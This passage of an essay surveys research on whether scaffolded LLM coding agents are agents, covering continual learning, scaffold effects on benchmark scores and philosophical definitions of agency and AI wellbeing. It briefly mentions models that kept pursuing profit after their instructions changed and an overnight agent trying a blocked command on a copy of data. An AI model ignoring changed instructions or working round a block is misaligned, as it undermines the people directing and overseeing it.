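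To put the lesson in the weights, engineers would first have to turn it into training examples. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models twenty facts one after another and found that a model could recite a new fact more easily than use it. Varied examples helped more than repetition, so the training set should include the shopping baskets as well as the sentence in the note. The engineers would mix in older material, train the model, test it for lost skills and release it. The new model might then account for session expiry without a reminder, but it might also apply the server-time rule to other companies' projects, where the rule is false, unless the training made clear which project it applied to.

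Correcting the weights would also be harder than correcting the note. The same study found that a model sometimes still assigned a raised probability to a fact after it had stopped giving that fact in its answers. A developer who deletes the note knows that it is gone, but a model that no longer mentions server time may still assign it a raised probability.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* offers a way to compare the two agents that doesn't depend on where the fact is stored. It treats new information as internalised if a system can do more than repeat it, for example by combining it with older knowledge, bringing it up when it is only implicitly relevant, and replacing outdated beliefs. The benchmark covers retrieval and memory as well as weight updates. A good enough memory system would pass, while a model that could only recite the server-time rule would fail even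 though the rule was in its weights.

### Self-direction or weight change?

Composer's weights change several times a day, but Cursor's engineers choose the data, define the reward and decide whether to release each version. The overnight agent's model chose what to record, though its weights never change. "Endogenous" seems to describe the overnight agent's learning better than Composer's, even though Composer would have the better claim if changing weights were what made learning count towards agency.

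Definitions of agency that mention learning don't generally require changes to a model's weights. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* requires adaptation, which an LLM agent can do within a single session by reading an error message and changing its plan. Foster requires an agent to have memory, but the memory doesn't have to be in the model. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets learning aside and treats agency as the capacity to model the world, compare possible actions and choose the best.

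*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives Xing, Deng and Hou a better argument. Because the world is richer than any finite description, an agent has to keep interacting with it and updating its understanding and skills. A notes file is a finite description, and some of what an experienced developer knows, such as which fixes tend to look right but fail a month later, is hard to write down as rules. The comparison of eight methods supports this, since rewritten prompts did badly at picking up weak patterns in the company reports. This is a good reason to want weights that change, but like Xing's story of the hike, it concerns competence, not what makes something an agent.

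All these systems direct some of their own learning, but none of them chose the goal it serves. Zweiger and colleagues' model chose what to study, but its score on questions determined whether it had studied well. The Darwin Gödel Machine redesigned its tools to do better on a benchmark it hadn't chosen. The overnight agent's note was useful only because the developer wanted the logouts to stop. Students are in much the same position when somebody else sets the exam, except that they can decide the subject isn't worth learning.

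## How much of performance depends on the scaffold

*Critique of Agent Model* makes a claim about what an agent is and a prediction about performance. If Xing, Deng and Hou are right, systems that depend on scaffolding should do well on prescribed tasks and poorly on others. Researchers can test part of this prediction by running one model in several scaffolds, then several models in one scaffold, and comparing the scores.

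### Why the scaffold has no fixed share

Suppose researchers give a weak model and a strong model the same 100 tasks. Each model works first in a simple scaffold and then in a rich one that adds planning, memory and checks. These scores are invented:

| | Simple scaffold | Rich scaffold | Gain from the rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Strong model | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Gain from the strong model | 50 | 25 | |

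The best combination of model and scaffold beats the worst by 55 points. The scaffold accounts for 30 of those points (55%) if the researchers upgrade it before the model, but only 5 (9%) if they upgrade it afterward. Neither order is more correct, so the scaffold's share of the improvement has no single value.

The useful number is the strong model's gain minus the weak model's, 5 − 30 = −25. It is negative here because the rich scaffold mostly supplies what the weak model lacks and the strong one already has. It would be zero if the scaffold helped both models equally, and positive if only a strong model could use the scaffold well. Real experiments have produced negative, zero and positive differences.

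### Coding with 100 lines of scaffold

Coding results most resemble the invented table. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects scores on fixing real software bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed between 33.6% and 53.6% of them, depending on the scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 77.6% in OpenHands, a full-featured agent framework, and 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python. Changing the model made far more difference than switching between these two scaffolds, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent.

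These scores come from different teams' systems rather than one controlled experiment, and the gap for a strong model can also be larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a 9.5-point difference for Opus 4.5 between Claude Code and another harness.

Still, 100 lines of code are too few to encode a procedure for repairing software. Mini-SWE-agent can do little more than run the loop and pass commands along, so nearly all the skill must come from the model. This weakens Xing, Deng and Hou's premise that external scaffolding supplies much of the structure in current agents, though they could welcome it as a sign that competence inside the model is what counts. As models get better at coding with a bare loop, coding agents look less like the engineered workflow they criticise.

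### Comparisons on other tasks

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), or HAL, tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* highlights some of HAL's largest gaps between scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for coding, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, fell from 46% to 12%. The change of scaffold lowered both models' scores by 34 points, more than the 22 points separating the two models in either scaffold.

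Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, designed an experiment to isolate the scaffold's effect and published his hypotheses before running it. GAIA's questions require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** is a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater** prompts the same model to play three roles, one that divides up the task, one that carries out the pieces and one that reviews progress.
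- **Planner-then-Executor** has the model write a complete plan without tools, then carry it out.

Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic's models fit this expectation on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the small Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the order reversed for these models. Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct by 19 points with Haiku, 22 with Sonnet and 28 with Opus, which rose from 56% to 84%. Model strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because switching from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater made no clear difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

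The 28-point gap leaves out runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The fault arose when models fetched web pages, so the excluded runs may have been harder than average, and the true gap could lie between the two figures. ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, yet with Gemini they scored 75.2% and 86.0% on the harder questions, so organisation alone can matter, though 86 questions give only a rough estimate. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help more when the model isn't allowed to reason at length by itself.

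The run records contain clues to why structure helped. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for Planner-then-Executor. When a tool call went wrong partway through, ReAct still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for Planner-then-Executor. The rater may catch errors, or a written plan may remain usable after them, but Starace did not test either explanation.

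Smaller comparisons can mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks and found that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by 0.267. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted 15 tasks once each, so this is a difference of four tasks.

### Ranking models or ranking systems

If scaffolds change scores this much, a leaderboard may not show which model is best. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed from one harness to another, but Starace cites work on 33 scaffolds in which the ranking stayed stable.

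Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, help to explain the disagreement. They analysed 29,923 runs from HAL, by then covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the models:

reliability = σ²_M / ( σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a) )

Here σ²_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. σ²_IM measures how much a model's advantage depends on the task, σ²_MA measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and σ²_e is the unexplained variance. The benchmark has n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking of models would stay the same with new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

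Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain n_i. Suppose σ²_M and σ²_MA are both 1 and the benchmark uses two scaffolds. However many tasks it includes, its reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67. With ten scaffolds, the limit is 1/(1 + 1/10) = 0.91.

On the nine real benchmarks, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. For ranking complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. Whether two scaffolds put models in the same order also depended heavily on the benchmark, with agreement of 0.151 on a web-browsing test and 0.852 on a test of reproducing scientific results. A study that finds stable rankings and one that finds reversals could therefore both be right about the benchmarks they used. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are uncertain. For the web-browsing test, agreement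 could plausibly be from 0.004 to 0.577.

Total scores can also hide what a scaffold does, because two scaffolds with the same total can be good at different tasks. Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether models or scaffolds differed more in overall strength, but they put the probability at 84% that success on a particular task varied more with the scaffold than with the model.

These results favour attributing competence to the whole system, as Foster does, since that is what the tests measure reliably. They don't show that agency also belongs to the whole system. In a racing team, for example, only the driver is trying to win, even though the results depend on the car as well.

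### ARC-AGI-3 and a model's memory of its own reasoning

Unfamiliar tasks are a better test of Xing, Deng and Hou's prediction. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Its score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes from ARC Prize. Two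 earlier OpenAI models show similarly large gaps:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which also explains the difference. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history nearly tripled the score and reduced the model's output to a sixth of what it had been.

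When GPT-6 Astra came out, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributed the difference between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% to the harness, but its headline understates the model's contribution. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, on games that aren't public, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points without the harness, and the harness then added 37.

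The harness also changed how much the model's reasoning effort mattered. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. The extra effort in the Standard harness may mostly have made up for reasoning the model had lost, so testing only in that harness could overstate how much reasoning Astra needs to play these games.

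The adapter contains no strategy for any game. It preserves the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can continue without starting again. This memory is external on the location reading of "internalised" because the scaffold maintains it, although the model produced everything in it.

Astra also built something like the world model that GIC would train separately. It recorded objects, rules and planned moves in its notes, using a compact notation of its own. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote its own programs to simulate each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results in this harness as the performance of the model and its tools combined.

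A scaffold can also contain much more of the solution. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone award for open-source entries with a small model that ARC Prize (2026) describes as treating each game like an interactive coding problem. By December, Tufa Labs had won the full ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Small commercial models do far worse on ARC Prize's own leaderboard, which lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest how much engineers can improve a small model's performance when they know what kind of test it will face. Tufa Labs' entry fits Xing, Deng and Hou's account of scaffolding much better than the Provider Adapter does.

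### Two surveys of where the progress is

Two surveys of LLM agents describe progress as moving in opposite directions. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, argue that planning, tool use and memory are moving into the model. They write the older kind of agent as

a = f_pipeline(π_θ),

where the model's own policy π_θ is one component and hand-written logic f_pipeline determines the final action a. In the newer kind, which they call model-native, the agent's policy simply is the model's policy: π_agent ≡ π_θ.

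Their evidence is a series of trained systems. For planning, they cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. For tool use, they cite o3, which learned when to call tools as part of its reasoning, and for memory, models trained to manage their own context. Products changed too, from Google's first Deep Research agent, which followed an engineered sequence of searches, to OpenAI's, a version of o3 trained for the whole task. SR²AM's learned planning is a later example of the same trend.

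Zhou and colleagues see an outward shift from weights to prompts to harnesses. They count as part of this shift stored memory, written skills, and protocols, which are fixed formats for communicating with tools and other agents. As evidence, they offer the growing range of systems built this way and a comparison to a shopping list.

Neither survey reports a controlled comparison, and each selects systems that fit its account. Sang and colleagues' examples show that training can replace a hand-built pipeline, but they don't show that a trained model stops benefiting from a good scaffold. Zhou and colleagues show that developers keep building external structure, but this doesn't prove that the structure causes most of the improvement.

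Separating decisions from storage resolves much of the apparent conflict. Sang and colleagues mostly describe what makes the decisions, while Zhou and colleagues mostly describe where information and procedures are kept. A model can learn when to write a note even though the note is stored in a file. The equation π_agent ≡ π_θ is too strong if taken literally, because o3 still needs software to run its searches and return the results.

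They disagree about what developers should do next. Sang and colleagues expect the trained model to become, in effect, the system itself. Zhou and colleagues think reliability comes from dividing the work well between the model and what surrounds it, and they look forward to harnesses that improve themselves, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's does. In the coding results, a newer model did nearly as well with 100 lines of scaffold as with a large framework, which supports Sang and colleagues. But Starace found that the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from added structure on hard questions, as Zhou and colleagues' view would suggest.

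ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the two trends depend on each other. OpenAI trains its models in conversations where their earlier reasoning stays available, and its products also keep it available. When a harness removed that reasoning, the models played much worse. A skill may therefore be in the weights and still depend on a scaffold like the one used in training.

### Prescribed tasks and long tasks

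All this evidence bears on the premise that scaffolding prepares a system only for tasks its engineers foresaw. However, engineers may prescribe the steps of a task, as in a workflow, or someone may prescribe only the goal.

Scaffolded systems are not limited to prescribed steps. Nobody wrote a procedure for the ARC-AGI-3 games into the Provider Adapter. Long tasks are further evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Engineers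 could not have written out every step of work that takes a skilled person more than three working days.

These figures depend on scaffolds too. Starace notes that for an earlier study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest. Starace also notes that METR treats its published horizons as lower bounds. Some of the measured growth could therefore come from better scaffolds, though this would do little to support the claim that scaffolding holds systems back.

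The evidence is weaker for tasks without a prescribed goal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work, which draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can safely work alone for 27 hours. Zhu and Cai point out that succeeding half the time is not enough for many uses, and they accept a longer horizon as evidence of capability but not of lasting autonomy. ARC-AGI-3 goes a little further because the player must work out the goal, but ARC Prize stresses that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

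Some of METR's latest tests required judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Xing, Deng and Hou would expect this kind of weakness, but scaffolding may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Sang and colleagues acknowledge that rewards for open-ended research are hard to define even when the whole agent is a single trained model. A GIC system trained with rewards would face the same difficulty.

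A high score doesn't show how much of the work the system did for itself, either. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) says that heavy scaffolding can raise performance while reducing autonomy. It recommends reporting results at several levels, from an open instruction through a list of skills to a fully scripted pipeline. An open instruction tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a detailed script tests whether it can carry one out. Two systems that repair the logout bug get the same score even if one followed a script and the other worked out its own approach. Reporting by level would show that difference, but neither result would be relevant to someone who thinks an agent must also choose its own goals.

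## Definitions of agency and whether scaffolded systems meet them

Some definitions of agency require a system to choose its own goals, and others don't specify where the goals come from. The overnight agent therefore meets only some of these definitions. Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often call systems agents without implying that they have experiences or robust moral responsibility.

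### Adapting when actions have new effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) informally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions had different effects. If someone changed the project's test command so that it restarted the server instead of running the tests, a fixed script would keep issuing the command all night. The overnight agent would probably see from the output that no tests had run and look for another way to run them.

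Whether that counts as altering the agent's policy depends on how "policy" is defined. If the policy is the fixed function that turns a context into a response, only the input changed. If it is the way the whole system does the task, the policy changed when the agent stopped using the command.

Kenton and colleagues also have an algorithm for finding agents in causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what. It relies on extra "mechanism variables", which represent the rules that determine how the ordinary variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The algorithm can find an agent in one version of a model and none in another that describes essentially the same situation. It also gives only a yes or a no, and MacDermott and colleagues consider it too theoretical to use in practice. The informal definition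 is more helpful for judging a coding agent.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling and colleagues build on that informal definition with three conditions (generating actions, modelling outcomes and adapting), each of which comes in degrees. The simplest outcome model contains only correlations, a better one predicts the effects of acting, and the best can also work out what would have happened if past actions had been different. Miehling and colleagues give an LLM the lowest grade for its outcome model, because it relies on correlations between prompts and responses, and for adaptation, because it adapts only through its context. They give people the highest grade on all three conditions.

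A scaffold can raise the first of those low grades. If it lets a model run a command on a copy of the database and read the result, the model can find out what its actions do. Miehling and colleagues argue that advanced abilities can emerge from a model's interactions with its environment and with other agents, so they don't have to be in the model itself. They also require autonomy only over means, so the overnight agent can meet that requirement even though the developer typed its goal.

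### Agency as a profile

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency with five separate ratings instead of one:

- **Goal-directedness.** At a minimum, crediting the system with goals helps an observer to predict what it does. At a higher level, the system chooses actions by the value of their expected outcomes, not by habit.
- **Autonomy.** The system can start acting without a prompt and relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers put in.
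- **Efficacy.** It affects the world without a person having to carry out its suggestions.
- **Planning.** It has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they make later ones possible.
- **Intentionality.** It acts for reasons, which for Dung probably requires it to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on its reasons and revise them.

Psychologists distinguish goals from habits in animals by making a reward worthless and checking whether the animal still works for it. A developer whose agent is looking for the cause of random logouts could run a similar test by telling it that the logouts are a deliberate security measure. If the agent keeps looking for the cause, it is acting out of something like habit. Some of the models that kept pursuing profit after their instructions changed would have failed this test.

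Dung considers an LLM on its own to lack both autonomy and efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and only produces text. Scaffolding can supply both, at least in part. The overnight agent's tools let it change files and run programs directly, and a scheduled wake-up would let it start work without a new request. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only internal structure counts towards agency.

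On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat starts its own activities and acquires new preferences during its life, but unlike the overnight agent, it can't plan a software repair, so neither has more agency than the other. A system is an agent if it is at least minimally goal-directed, a standard that bacteria meet but tables and pocket calculators don't.

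Other graded accounts break agency down differently. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) divide it into seven capacities, while *Agency from a causal perspective* describes at least eight dimensions. Chai and Railton would call a robot vacuum an agent if it maps the room and checks for dust, as long as we keep its limits in mind. They observe that people still set most AI systems' goals, while humans and other natural agents can also change their ultimate goals.

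*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats agency as a matter of degree, but with a minimum. To be an agent at all, a system must have some form of perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a way of weighing what matters in the situation. The paper then sorts agents by whether someone holds a mandate over them, meaning an authorisation that this person can revoke. It classes a coding agent working for a developer as delegated, and an agent with no such mandate over it as autonomous, even if its goals came from someone else.

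### Stored sentences as beliefs and desires

The standard theory of action holds that an agent must have beliefs and desires that cause its actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some scaffolded systems already have them. Their main example is the generative agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023, which are characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a short written biography that includes its relationships and goals.

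The scaffold adds each character's observations to a file called the memory stream. Every night, it has an LLM plan the character's next day based on their long-term goals and important memories, and the character can revise this plan as events require. The scaffold also uses a process called reflection, in which it prompts the LLM to draw general conclusions from the memories, such as what the character values.

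Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a system has beliefs and desires if it has states that carry meaning, cause things to happen, and largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. One such generalisation is that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.
2. The sentences in a character's memory carry meaning. An observation can be true or false, and the world can satisfy a goal or fail to.
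3. The sentences also cause behaviour, because the LLM reads them when it plans.
4. The resulting behaviour makes sense in everyday terms. A character with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in the plan.
5. The stored sentences therefore function as beliefs, desires and plans.
6. Most other theories of belief and desire are less demanding. Some require only that a system is disposed to act as a believer would, or that its behaviour makes sense in the light of the beliefs.

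By the same reasoning, the overnight agent's note about server time is a belief, and the instruction to stop the logouts is a desire. Both helped cause the edit, which could therefore count as an action under the standard theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the LLM to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but isn't the person. They think the case for attributing beliefs is much stronger for the whole system than for the LLM alone, because the system stores its information in structured sentences and behaves more regularly. On their argument, the scaffold helps give the system a mind, whereas Xing, Deng and Hou treat it as a substitute for one.

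Some theories lead to a different conclusion, including a few that connect belief or desire to conscious experience. Another version of the paper, *AI Wellbeing* (2025), also concedes that psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the roles that scientific psychology gives them, might reject its conclusion because these systems are built so differently from people.

#### Does the sentence do what it says?

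An English sentence in a file need not play the role its wording suggests. A scaffold could store the opposite of every task and reverse it again before the model reads it, so the file would contain "break the login page" while the agent repaired the page. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that a sentence's role depends on how the system processes it, so this sentence would be a desire to repair the page. On that view, however, a file's wording is weak evidence of what an agent wants, and finding out requires checking how the sentence affects behaviour.

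The evidence is mixed on whether everyday psychology is "largely true" of the stored values. The models in Zhao and Zhao's tests acted on their written profiles only some of the time, which makes it doubtful. Bradley's *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025) also argues that the behaviour and architecture of language agents cast doubt on whether they have the relevant mental states.

#### Goals without desires

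Patrick Butlin's *The agency in language agents* raises a different problem. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it isn't obvious that these systems are agents, since they choose their outputs by querying a language model. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, summarises the test Butlin uses, which is that an agent must be able to use information about its goals to change itself so that it becomes more likely to reach them through several steps of interaction. Park and colleagues' characters pass because their memories and reflections can improve their later choices.

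Butlin denies that this gives them desires. According to the slides, he uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has an urge to turn on any radio he finds switched off but sees no value in doing so. The urge combines with his beliefs to produce action, yet it seems to give him no reason to act. Butlin concludes that for a system to have desires, the process that selects its actions must have the function of serving its objectives, which is uncertain for a model trained to predict text. The system must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent, for instance by giving up one that keeps causing frustration.

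The second condition seems too strong for agency, though it may be right for desire. Butlin himself accepts that Park and colleagues' characters are agents. If he is right, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument does not show that these characters have desires, but they could still be agents in a less demanding sense than the standard theory's.

#### Who is the puppeteer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether their approach attributes beliefs to too many things. A novelist may work out what each character would do given that character's beliefs and desires, but the characters don't have minds. To exclude such cases, they propose the Reality Requirement, which says that a thing has no mental states of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. For example, a puppeteer's beliefs about how a marionette should move explain its movements.

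The developer isn't the overnight agent's puppeteer, because she was asleep when it tried the blocked command on a copy of the data and had no beliefs about that step. The LLM might be, if it has its own beliefs and desires about what the agent should do next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the case for the LLM having beliefs is weaker than the case for the agent having them, and that even if the objection succeeded, an artificial system, the LLM, would still have beliefs.

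That second reply protects their conclusion about AI wellbeing but not the claim that the scaffolded system has the mind. If the LLM were the puppeteer, the mind would be inside the model, where Xing, Deng and Hou would prefer to find it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein study this possibility by examining LLMs' internal representations and dispositions to act.

### More demanding definitions

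Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed three conditions for agency in 2009, which Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) summarise in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be a source of its own activity (interactional asymmetry), and determine its own goals or norms (normativity). Without the first condition, each agent would need another agent to draw its boundary, and so on without end.

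The overnight agent fails the first condition because engineers set its boundary when they decided which files and tools belonged to it. It meets the second only in part, because the developer's request started the run, although the agent then initiated most of its interactions with the project. It fails the third because the developer's tests defined success.

In 2016 McGregor criticised this definition as hard to express mathematically and proposed judging agency from an observer's point of view. Ohmura and colleagues answer that predicting a system's behaviour doesn't explain the mechanism that starts an action. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that a person and an LLM together can produce "midtended" agency, in which the LLM comes closer to producing the person's intentions than earlier tools did. A developer who lets her agent suggest what to work on next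 might be an example.

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) argues that full autonomy requires the self-production mentioned earlier. It calls LLM agents "semi-autonomous" and their apparent agency a facade, because the underlying process is mathematics on large arrays of numbers. It also argues that words such as "belief" and "planning" add no detail to that mathematics and can hide how the system works. But a complete description of a person's brain cells wouldn't mention beliefs either, and we don't usually take that as a reason to deny that people have them. The self-production requirement is therefore a better reason to exclude LLM agents than the mathematics is.

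*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) denies that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because they work within rigid limits set by pre-programmed objectives. This description fits a fixed workflow better than it fits the overnight agent.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil look for a threshold for agency that cats could meet. They define an agent as a system that things can be "up to", as scratching the couch is up to a cat but shedding hair isn't. An agent's actions depend on what it has learned and achieved, the ways it can act, and its environment. Its actions and goals change these in turn. They concluded in 2024 that LLMs were not yet agents, and suggested working toward agency by combining Park and colleagues' architecture with tool-using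 modules like those in Coscientist, a system for scientific research.

Today's coding agents have both memory and tools, so they resemble what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil had in mind. It was largely up to the overnight agent how to repair the logouts, but not whether to repair them. Its notes can also influence what it does tomorrow. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that neither whether nor how a Mars rover explores is up to the rover, so the overnight agent is at least closer to their threshold than the rover.

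### The overnight agent under each definition

| Definition | Is it an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* | Yes, if changing its approach within a session counts | It would stop using a command that no longer worked |
| Miehling and colleagues | Yes, to a moderate degree | It acts towards a goal, can test the effects of its actions, and adapts through its context |
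| Dung | Yes, with an uneven profile | It plans and acts directly on software, but needs someone to start it |
| *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* | Yes, a delegated one | It works for the developer under authority that she can withdraw |
| Standard theory, using Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument | Probably | The request and the notes help to cause its actions, but may not amount to desires and beliefs |
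| Butlin's test, as Sorbonne Université reports it | Probably | It uses failed tests to choose later steps that serve the goal |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* | Borderline | How to do the job is up to it, but whether to do it is not |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, as Ohmura and colleagues report them | No | It doesn't set its own boundary or norms |
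| Gardner and Baulin | No, only "agentic" | It doesn't produce or maintain itself |

These verdicts apply to the model and scaffold as a single system. Drawing the system's boundary elsewhere could change some of them.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on how the overnight agent works. Gardner and Baulin could accept that it changed its plan after each failed test, and Miehling and colleagues could accept that it depends on people for its hardware, but they would still disagree about whether to call it an agent because they use the word differently. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and being the real originator of one's actions. They acknowledge that researchers differ over which level should count, so much of the argument about where agency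 begins is about vocabulary.

Other disagreements are about facts. According to the Sorbonne slides, Butlin thinks that designers fixed the goals of Park and colleagues' characters and that reflection changes only the characters' memories, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the goals can evolve. Researchers could check this by reading the code and the run records. They could also find out whether LLMs have learned to reason about how to reach goals or only to imitate people who do, but that would require better methods for studying the models' internals.

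Theories of mind are harder to classify. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts instrumentalist accounts, on which to have goals is to show the right pattern of behaviour, with realist accounts, which require real internal representations that the system uses in its calculations. More records from the overnight run won't show which account is correct. But the choice isn't just about how to use words, because a theory of belief also has to make sense of people and animals.

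Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent, and engineers could look for these in a coding agent. Suppose its notes contain two conflicting claims, that sessions expire by server time and that they expire by local time. A system that detects and resolves the conflict has a mechanism that a simple store of sentences lacks, whether that mechanism is in the weights or in the scaffold.

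### What turns on the answer

Whether a scaffolded system is an agent makes no difference to a developer who just wants a logout problem fixed, but it matters more for how people should treat AI systems. On one leading theory of wellbeing, a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a system with desires could be harmed. They consider it reasonable to be at least 10% confident that some AI systems already have wellbeing, and they compare the risk of harming such systems to pressing a button for ten dollars when there is a 10% chance that it will torture a real person.

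*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more cautious, claiming only that the technology exists to create key properties of systems with wellbeing. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that consciousness, or more exactly sentience, is still required. To judge whether the overnight agent has wellbeing, someone would have to know whether it has desires and, if Veit is right, whether it can feel anything, not just whether it meets some definition of agency.

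Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a clear threshold for agency because people treat agents differently from machines. They say we rely on machines but trust other people to understand why something is wrong. But by their own account a cat is an agent, and people don't trust cats to understand this, so the word "agent" is a poor guide to who deserves that trust.

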